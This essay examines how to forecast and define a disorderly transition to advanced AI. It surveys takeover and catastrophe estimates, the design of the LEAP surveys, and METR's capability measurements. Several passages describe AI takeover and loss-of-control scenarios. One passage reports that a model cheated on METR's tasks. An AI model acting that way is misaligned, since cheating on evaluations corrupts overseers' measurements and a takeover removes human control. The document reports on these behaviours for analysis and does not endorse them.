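# Forecasting a disorderly transition to advanced AI, and testing estimates close to certainty

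## What the forecast claims and what a probability near 100% means

A disorderly transition to advanced AI is a move to AI systems that can do most paid cognitive work, with serious disruption along the way because institutions respond too late or inconsistently. Some forecasters think such a transition is almost certain. They argue that AI systems improve over months while laws, firms and public services change over years, so the technology will keep arriving in places that have not prepared for it. The credit-rating firm Egan-Jones has called such a transition "all but certain".

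Many people worry about a disorderly transition without claiming that it is almost certain. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence open letter from Stanford's digital economy lab. They wrote that AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They used the words "may" and "could" and gave no probability, and they would need much more evidence to say "almost certainly".

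A forecast of a disorderly transition also needs a definition of "disorderly", and nobody has settled on one for AI. There is no standard numerical forecast either. People have published quite a few estimates for related events, which are easy to mistake for forecasts of disorder.

### Dates, extinction and takeover

Someone could accept a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive and still expect either a calm or a chaotic transition. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile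 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The date does limit how high some forecasts can go, though. If a disorderly transition only counts once AGI exists, then disorder by 2050 cannot be more probable than AGI by 2050, and a forecaster who shares the panel's median can give it at most about 50%. To reach 95%, that forecaster would have to set a later deadline or count disruption from weaker systems.

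Human extinction is a far narrower event than disorder. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 existential risk tournament, distinguishes a catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people remain. Mass unemployment plus a year of failing payment systems would meet neither definition, but most people would call it disorderly.

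An AI takeover is a loss of human control to AI systems. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, defined it in a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but deaths are not part of the definition. A disorderly transition, by contrast, can happen with humans in charge throughout, if they manage it badly.

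Nearly any takeover would also count as a disorderly transition, because somebody would have failed to respond in time, but a disorderly transition need not involve a takeover. So for a given deadline, the probability of disorder should be at least about as high as the probability of takeover, and it could be far higher. If the chance of takeover is 10%, it follows only that the chance of disorder is at least about 10%. An estimate of 95% needs a further argument about disorder itself.

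### Degrees of belief, and how to check them

The transition to advanced AI will happen at most once, so a probability for it is a degree of belief rather than a simple frequency. For example, someone who believes a claim at 90% should regard risking $9 to win $1 on it as fair. Those stakes give odds of 9 to 1, which is the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

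A single outcome rarely shows that a forecaster was wrong. Someone who gave an event a 95% probability may just have been unlucky if it didn't happen. An outsider can instead check a long record to see whether about 95% of the events the forecaster rated at 95% happened. This match between probabilities and outcomes is called calibration. Forecasters grade records with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a probability and an outcome into a penalty or reward.

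None of that works without resolution, which means deciding whether the event happened under rules set beforehand. An event can seem to meet those rules without doing so. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the suspension did not settle the question, because the models were already out and the question concerned initial release. The AGI question is instead resolved by vote, when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. A forecast of disorder needs a rule of this kind before its percentage means much.

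Forecasters usually take a starting probability from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. For AI the candidates include industrialisation, electrification and the internet, which are too few to support a very high probability. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for small samples. If the event happened in all *n* past cases, and every underlying frequency seemed equally likely at the outset, the probability for the next case is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten disorderly transitions out of ten would give 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99% would take 98 in a row, and 99.9% would take 998.

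There have not been 98 technological transitions of this size. Anyone who gives a probability well above the low nineties is therefore relying mainly on an argument about how AI and institutions work, rather than on the historical record.

### Why the last few points cost so much

Raising a probability from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while raising it from 50% to 59%, also nine percentage points, multiplies them by only about 1.4.

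| Probability | Odds in favour | Chance it does not happen | Increase in odds over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 | |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 | 9 times |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 11 times |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 times |

Odds are the right scale here because evidence multiplies them. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the evidence's probability if the transition will be disorderly to its probability if the transition will be orderly. Moving from 90% to 99% takes evidence with a ratio of about ten, beyond what justified the 90%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% takes another factor of about ten. Together, the two steps multiply the odds by 111.

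Ratios that large are hard to find. Suppose a forecaster at 90% learns that a major legislature has missed its own deadline for an AI law. She thinks this news is 90% likely if the transition will be disorderly and 60% likely if it will be orderly, since legislatures often miss deadlines. The ratio is 1.5, so her odds go from 9 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. She would need six pieces of news that strong to reach 99%, and twelve to reach 99.9%. They would also have to be independent. Six missed deadlines in one gridlocked parliament would count for much less, because the same gridlock could explain them all.

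In this discussion, "very high" usually means a probability of 95% or more. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, which is a strong claim but not an unusual one. An estimate of 99.9% leaves only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the forecaster is wrong for any reason, including having misunderstood the problem.

### What the 2026 numbers are about

The best-known estimates from 2026 range from a fraction of a percent to even odds. Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. He published his estimate in an open letter to his family on November 26, and *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the key sentence. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave his estimate in an October TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

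Christiano gave a three-year figure in Toronto and a one-year figure in an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave in September. The LEAP experts' headline figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

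| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, in Faisal | AI destroys or disempowers humanity | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Similar to a coin toss |
| Jurkovic, in Faisal | No holiday celebrations, because of an AI takeover or badly disrupted daily life | End of 2027 | None attached | 5–20% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None for the deaths; actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide | None attached | About 50% |
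| Hubinger, in Fortune | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None attached | Above 10% |
| Christiano, in Patel | AI takeover | One year, from November 2026 | None; higher if developers go full speed ahead | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, in Wells | AI takeover | Three years, from November 2026 | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| LEAP experts (median), from the Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | None | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
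| LEAP experts (median), from the Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | 62% |

The two LEAP rows are the clearest evidence that the probability depends on which event is being forecast. In the same survey, with the same 2050 deadline, the same panel gave 2% for an event with a threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths and 62% for one with a threshold of 50 deaths.

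In *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" outcomes within five years under business as usual. The study counts a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, even if no one dies, so its results can sound much gloomier than LEAP's without necessarily implying deaths.

Conditions matter nearly as much, and people often leave them out when they repeat a forecast. Jurkovic's 50% estimate applies only if nobody deliberately slows frontier development. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits that condition. To calculate the overall probability, a reader also needs the chance of a slowdown and the risk if one happens. As a hypothetical example, if a slowdown has a 40% chance and would cut the risk to 20%, the overall probability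 is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%.

Two sources state the condition on Christiano's forecast differently. Wells gives it as development continuing as fast as possible, while EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives it as AI labs failing to take proactive steps. These are different scenarios, since a lab could take proactive steps while still developing AI at full speed. Wells is the more reliable source here because he quotes the lecture directly.

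Christiano's two figures are consistent once their conditions are included. A steady 10% a year adds up to only 27% over three years, and a 50% chance over three years requires about 21% a year. But Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk is "significantly more" than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down, and he expects much of the risk to come later in the three years. In the same interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows. This is a forecast of timing, so it should not be added to the risk figures or substituted for them.

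Irving's 50% is a looser estimate. He says he isn't claiming precision, and he uses the figure to convey that the basic disputes about AI safety remain open. His 50% is closer to an expression of not knowing than to the result of a detailed model whose considerations happen to balance.

The spread is wider than differences in events and conditions can explain. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute took the median of four leading AI models' forecasts for a LEAP-style catastrophe, one that kills at least 10% of humanity, in the next 12 months. The median was 0.01%. Christiano's figure for takeover over a similar period is about a thousand times higher. Even if only one takeover in ten killed that many people, a hundredfold disagreement about the risk itself would remain. Timing may account for some of it. LEAP's experts answered in May and June, and the AI models in September.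 Christiano spoke in November, after hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results that he cites as a reason for changing his view.

Work from the Clark Center, a finance research centre at the University of Chicago, is only loosely related to the other sources here. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column from September, leaves aside the chance of extinction and discusses overvalued shares, concentrated investment and circular financing. The centre also asked its panel of finance experts whether investment in AI endangers the wider economy. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* reports their answers as "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain", with no probability or deadline. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed, likening the boom to the bet on the internet in 1999. A crash could also happen because AI falls short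 of investors' expectations, which is close to the opposite of AI advancing faster than institutions can adapt.

None of these figures is an estimate of disorder itself. Jurkovic's 5–20% comes nearest because it includes badly disrupted daily life, but it also includes takeover and runs only to the end of 2027. Optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel agreed on the mechanism behind the disorder forecast, which is that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. But the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at only 5% under rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans by 2030, and at 1% under slow progress. An expert could consistently hold that view and give a disorderly transition a 95% probability, because most of the ways a transition can go badly kill far fewer than one person in ten.

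## Writing a definition that can be judged true or false

A forecaster who assigns a 95% probability to a disorderly transition should be able to describe the outcomes that make up the other 5%, but most versions of the claim make that hard. If unemployment rises by two percentage points and falls back within three years, some readers will call it disorder, others will call it an ordinary recession, and both groups can say the outcome supports their view.

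Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, uses a "clairvoyance test" to catch wording like this. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact could answer yes or no without first asking what it meant. The guide *'Operationalizable' questions* gives Tetlock's example "Will the US decline as a world power?", which is unlikely to pass because it doesn't define decline. Asking whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050 does much better.

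The better question is also narrower than the worry behind it. The US could fall to second place and remain the strongest military power, or keep first place while its alliances fall apart. Tetlock's remedy is to ask several precise questions about the same theme. AI forecasting has the same problem. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that prediction platforms probably give earlier dates for AGI than surveys do because the platforms need concrete criteria, and narrow criteria are easier to meet.

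### Six choices, in order

The definition starts with the threshold for advanced AI, because the other choices depend on it. The threshold could be that a system able to do most paid cognitive work exists inside one laboratory, that most firms use it, or that its effects show in the employment statistics. Sarma and colleagues call these stages capability, deployment and societal transformation. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be right. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

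A forecast about jobs should probably date the arrival of advanced AI from its deployment, since a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use won't put accountants out of work. A forecast about cyberattacks or weapons needs an earlier date, because a single copy of the model could cause harm before deployment.

The transition then needs a start and an end. One option is a fixed window, say ten years from the threshold. If the transition instead ended when institutions caught up, the forecast would be true by definition, because institutions would be behind for exactly as long as the transition lasted. Starting the window today would also count damage from today's weaker systems, so the forecast would be partly about events in 2027.

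Next come the signs of disorder, each with a number and a place attached. For the United States, a forecaster might choose these six:

- The unemployment rate rises by at least three percentage points within 12 months.
- A cyberattack or software failure stops a national payment system for 48 hours.
- The government takes over or recapitalises one of the 20 largest banks.
- Income and payroll tax receipts fall by 10% in a year when GDP grows.
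- An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.
- The government orders a widely used AI model off the market for at least 30 days.

The last item is ambiguous, because an order to withdraw a model could mean that the government panicked or that it used a working safety regime. The forecaster has to decide in advance how to count such an order, or drop the item.

Several of the other signs can occur without AI. The pandemic, for example, raised US unemployment by more than ten percentage points in two months in 2020. So the definition needs a causal link to slow adaptation, which is the hardest part for the clairvoyant to judge. "Because institutions responded too late" is a claim about what would have happened if they had responded sooner, and someone who knows everything that will happen may not know that.

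A forecaster could instead count a sign only if an official inquiry, reporting within two years, lists a late response to AI among the main causes. Or she could name the responses she has in mind, such as wage insurance for displaced workers, and count a sign only if none of them was in force when it occurred. This version requires measuring response lag, the time from a capability appearing to a working response being in force. It is easier to check than an inquiry's findings, but it is weaker evidence of causation, because the missing responses might have made no difference. She could also drop the causal clause altogether. The forecast would then cover disruption during the transition for any reason, which is easier to satisfy and so should have a higher probability.

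A later deadline raises the probability of disorder even if the yearly risk stays the same. If disorder has a 10% chance of starting each year, the chance that it has started reaches 41% after five years, 65% after ten and 95% after 29. The forecaster must also say what happens if advanced AI hasn't arrived by the deadline. Suppose she gives its arrival a 50% chance, and gives disorder a 95% chance if it arrives. Her answer should be about 48% if a failure to arrive counts as "no", but 95% if it voids the question.

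Finally, somebody has to check the data and announce the result. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends choosing authoritative sources that publish regularly, considering edge cases, and naming a fallback in case the source stops publishing. Fallbacks matter more than usual here because a disorderly transition might damage statistical agencies. If no statistic is suitable, a panel can vote, as LEAP's panel will on whether AGI exists.

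A finished question might read, "Within ten years of LEAP's panel voting that AGI exists, will at least three of the six signs occur in the United States, each followed within two years by an official inquiry that lists a late response to AI among the main causes?" The question is void if the panel hasn't voted that way by the end of 2040. It is clumsy, and plenty of people would choose different signs, but a clairvoyant could answer it with little further explanation.

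### What existing accounts count as disorder

Climate finance has established meanings for "orderly" and "disorderly". The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios for the move to a low-carbon economy. Its 2020 overview described disorderly action as "late, disruptive, sudden and/or unanticipated". In the disorderly scenario, governments introduce climate policies only in 2030 and must then cut emissions more sharply than in the orderly scenario to meet the same temperature target (NGFS, 2020). In the current version of its scenarios, NGFS also counts policies that diverge across countries and sectors as disorderly.

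Scenarios in which the response fails outright have names other than "disorderly". In a "hot house world", global efforts are too weak to halt significant warming, and in "too little, too late", a late, uncoordinated transition fails to limit the physical damage. Anyone applying the word "disorderly" to AI should say whether it includes a world that never responds.

The NGFS defines disorder by the timing and coordination of policy, so a disorderly transition needn't cause a larger loss. In NGFS (2025), transition costs reach 1.6% of GDP by 2050 in the orderly Net Zero 2050 scenario but stay below 1% in Fragmented World, which the report gives as an example of a disorderly transition. A likely reason is that countries in Fragmented World do less of the transition, so they spend less on it but suffer more climate damage.

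These terms don't transfer neatly to AI. NGFS can call a climate policy late relative to a temperature target, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Divergence between countries would be far too easy a test. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues at the IMF, 2026) already describes a lack of harmonised international standards on AI safety, so if divergence were enough, a disorderly AI transition would be certain because it would already have begun.

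Forecasters can't take a probability from NGFS's short-term scenarios, either. NGFS designed them mainly for stress tests and assigns them no probabilities, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS short-term scenarios for central banks and supervisors*.

Barhoumi and colleagues also describe a December 2025 exercise in which about 50 IMF staff, AI experts and economists worked through two futures over a five-year horizon. In both, AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, but the technology spread at different speeds. In the baseline, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slowed adoption, and the pressure on public finances was gradual but persistent. In "runaway diffusion", mass job losses weakened household finances, defaults put pressure on banks, and wage taxes brought in less just as social spending rose. The participants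 thought these pressures could grow faster than labour markets, fiscal systems and financial oversight could adapt.

That is the closest of these accounts to describing disorder caused by slow institutions. It leaves out war, AI takeover and most other catastrophes, and gives no probabilities. In their first session, the participants assumed that governments would not change their policies. The strains they listed are therefore what could happen under that assumption, and aren't evidence that the assumption is correct.

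Slow institutions are part of what keeps the baseline gradual, which makes a definition harder to write. A hospital that takes six years to approve an AI system is adapting slowly, but it is also spreading the shock over six years. A definition that treats every delay as a failure would count delays that soften the shock as part of the disorder.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sets a much stricter standard in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025). In his scenario, AI progress speeds up, and governments and companies make decisions under time pressure. Every actor behaves plausibly given its incentives, but institutions fail to coordinate, and at least one of war, misuse by a single actor, a power grab by a company or country, or rogue AI leads to an irreversible catastrophe. An economic crisis that a country recovers from would not qualify.

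Parts of Hobbhahn's story would pass the clairvoyance test. In it, for example, at least three developers are within six months of one another, so no company has a decisive lead, and the US has passed no major law on the safety of frontier models. The ending is vaguer, because he sets no threshold for a catastrophe. He also calls the story his median scenario *for catastrophe* and thinks that AI development could plausibly go very well, so it would be wrong to quote the story as his forecast of what will happen.

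Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). He describes several overlapping ways for the transition to go very badly, including misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a shift towards authoritarian countries. His last category is the "hot mess", where many smaller problems combine and no single cause stands out. He guesses that if the transition ends badly, it will be this way, but he thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

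Barak's example of a hot mess starts with job losses and a public backlash. After a terrorist attack that uses AI, the US government panics and restricts all new models, and the US and China end up in a secret arms race. Some of the harm comes from governments overreacting, which a definition based only on lateness would miss. Barak also calls the hot mess a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", which makes it almost impossible to rule out, and he says that 2030 could also be 2035 or 2040. Such a loose definition and date are fine in an essay about what to prepare for, but they wouldn't work in a forecasting question.

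Suppose AI puts five million Americans out of work, Congress takes four years to extend unemployment insurance, and employment recovers within a decade. The IMF exercise covers strains like these, and the response would count as late under the NGFS approach. The scenario doesn't fit Hobbhahn's definition of a catastrophe or Barak's definition of a failed transition.

### How many signs are enough?

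The number of signs a definition requires can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster believes about AI. Suppose each of the six signs listed earlier has a 40% chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance that none occurs is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so the chance of at least one is 95%. The chance of at least four is 18%, and the chance of all six is 0.4%.

The signs are unlikely to be independent, though, because a wave of job losses would cut tax receipts and strain banks at the same time. If, at the other extreme, the six signs always occurred together or not at all, every one of those probabilities would be 40%. The middle column below shows an intermediate case, with an even chance of a harsh world, where each sign has a 70% chance, and a mild one, where each has a 10% chance. The overall chance of each sign is still 40%.

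| Signs required | Independent | Partly linked | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95% | 73% | 40% |
| At least two | 77% | 55% | 40% |
| At least four | 18% | 37% | 40% |
| All six | 0.4% | 6% | 40% |

A forecaster who thinks the signs are independent can therefore report 95% under a loose definition or 0.4% under a strict one without changing her beliefs. If the signs tend to occur together, the probability is lower under the loose definition and higher under the strict one. So a forecaster who counts any single sign as disorder and argues that everything is connected is giving a reason for a lower probability.

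Lengthening the list of signs also raises the probability. With ten independent signs at 40% each, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. The odds rise from about 20 to 1 to about 164 to 1, though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI or governments. A very high number may just reflect a loose definition. The simplest check is to ask the same forecaster for the probability of at least two signs, and then of at least four.

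### The Egan-Jones claim as three questions

Landymore (2026), in *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated*, quotes an Egan-Jones commentary called "It's Over". According to its summary, "the complete disruption of the economy is all but certain". Even a clairvoyant couldn't judge that claim true or false, because it has no date and "complete disruption" could describe either a depression or a boom in which new firms replace old ones.

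Three consequences predicted in the summary can be turned into forecasting questions: firms that sell professional advice will earn thinner margins, venture funds will return less, and house prices will come under pressure for a while.

1. Will operating income as a share of sales in US professional and technical services, excluding legal services, be at least three percentage points lower in 2028 than in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's Quarterly Financial Report?
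2. Will the annualised return on Cambridge Associates' US venture capital index be lower over the five years to the end of 2031 than over the five years to the end of 2026?
3. Will the Federal Housing Finance Agency's seasonally adjusted purchase-only house price index for the US be at least 5% lower in the fourth quarter of 2028 than in the third quarter of 2026?

The dates and thresholds are illustrative, and Egan-Jones might reject them. It could reasonably say, for instance, that short-term pressure on home prices might mean a 2% dip in 2027. But it would have to state that definition, so that readers could decide whether it matches what they took the end of the economy to mean.

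The margin question tests whether competition from AI pushes fees down, as Egan-Jones expects, but not whether consultants keep their jobs. A consultancy that replaces half its staff with AI and keeps its fees the same will have higher margins, so the answer could be "no" even during severe disruption for workers. Testing for job losses would need a fourth question based on employment data.

If "all but certain" means at least 95% and covers all three consequences together, then each must be at least 95% likely. If they were independent, each would have to be about 98% likely. Even if all three happened, they would fall well short of "complete disruption", since margins, investment returns and house prices can all fall in an ordinary recession.

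Egan-Jones's reason is that the latest models seem good and fast enough for widespread adoption. The quoted summary doesn't mention slow institutions. To turn this into a forecast of a disorderly transition, someone would have to add that better laws or faster-moving firms could have prevented the damage. Landymore also notes that Egan-Jones is a minor agency, whose predictions carry less weight than those of the big three.

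### The argument over LEAP's scenarios

Careful survey designers have trouble with wording too. In its first wave, LEAP set out three versions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. All three described what AI could do, whether or not people used it. In the slow version, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and produce a song as good as a major label's. Some homes had robots that could load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people.

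Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) that the lowest option, labelled "slow", described far too much progress. Respondents had no option for stagnation, and seeing such a capable system described as "slow" progress might have shifted their expectations. A stagnation option is easy enough to write. For example, one of the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, which appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that progress stalls and capabilities remain largely unchanged.

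Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, largely defended the design. Respondents had to choose the scenario that matched best, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose "slow", and Murphy thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand that. Adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer and the answers worse. Other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and some respondents had said that the slow scenario had already happened. But Murphy agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching", and promised to add them. Bouchard replied that those words don't reduce the anchoring.

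Bouchard has the better argument about the survey's design. A survey should offer the option of stagnation whether or not stagnation then occurs. The complaint that the slow scenario was wildly ambitious is less convincing in hindsight. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. By July 2026, Barak could cite an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry.

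Bouchard also brought up an older survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the answers depended heavily on their format. Respondents gave a median probability of human extinction by 2100 of 5% when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for a 1-in-X chance and shown examples such as being struck by lightning. Murphy answered that this was a problem with measuring very low probabilities, separate from the wording of scenarios. The problem also applies to forecasts near 100%, because a 99.9% chance of disorder is also a 0.1% chance of an orderly transition, so it would be worth asking for the number in both formats.

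The institute made a separate mistake when it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The survey had asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario in 2030. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that even a question about the panel's overall verdict would get a different answer from a question about AI itself. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if it happened and a 20% chance if it didn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" should then be 36%. At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question, and titotal doubts he was the only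 one.

The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute), to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel. He argued that researchers can score such answers, and that the question separates a stubborn respondent's own opinion from what the respondent expects other experts to conclude. He also said that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the other results stood, but recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and asking about the panel in separate questions.

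A survey about disorder would also need both questions, because a fallible panel makes very high probabilities harder to justify. If a forecaster is 95% sure of disorder and thinks the panel has a one in ten chance of judging wrongly whether or not disorder occurs, they should put the probability that the panel calls it disorder at only 86%.

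## Comparing the speed of AI progress with the speed of institutional adaptation

The usual reason to expect a disorderly transition is that AI changes faster than institutions do. People have made the same argument about other technologies for at least a century.

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for what happens when two parts of a society depend on each other and one changes first. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. American factories filled up with dangerous machinery from about 1870, but injured workers still had to sue under liability rules from an age of hand tools. Most states began passing workers' compensation laws only around 1910, so for some 40 years injured workers and their families bore most of the cost.

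Lawyers call a narrower version of this gap the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, who edited a 2011 book on it with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, argues that the gap is growing because technologies are developing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower. One objection is that existing law often already covers new technology. Someone who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, for example, has committed fraud under statutes that predate computers. The law lags only where old rules fit new conduct badly, so the absence of an AI law is by itself weak evidence of a lag.

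A forecaster cannot use either idea to tell a harmless gap from a dangerous one. She first has to measure how fast AI is progressing and how fast institutions are adapting.

### Keeping capability, adoption and response apart

Comparing AI test scores with a parliament's calendar leaves out the people who have to use the technology before it affects much. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A large language model is a method, for instance, and a code editor built on it is a product. Narayanan warns that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

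So the comparison needs separate measures of what the best systems can do, how many people use them, and when a response takes effect.

### Capability: METR's time horizon

The best-known capability measure is METR's time horizon, which rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
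2. It runs an AI agent on each task six times.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If a task takes a person *t* hours, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and *b* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

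The name misleads people. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. It also doesn't mean that the agent could do 12 hours of somebody's job, because few jobs are like METR's tests. The tasks are self-contained, with results that a computer can check, and the people METR times are new to the work, like freelancers on their first day.

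Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for a lot of work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

The time horizon is useful for this comparison because it has grown steadily. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that it has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161), and every 89 days since 2024.

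METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

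The doubling time has held up better than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that matters less here because a comparison with institutions needs only the rate. The rate could still be affected if stronger professionals did the harder tasks.

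Doublings of the AI time horizon also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easy to achieve, and a doubling now may represent more real improvement than one did in 2024.

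The measurements have also become less reliable as models reach the upper limit of the older task set. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks, and according to Metavert its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't regard either figure as robust. That scoring decision alone changes the estimate by at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress.

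A bigger uncertainty is how far any of this applies to ordinary work. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

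In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI and Google data on AI use within each company. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

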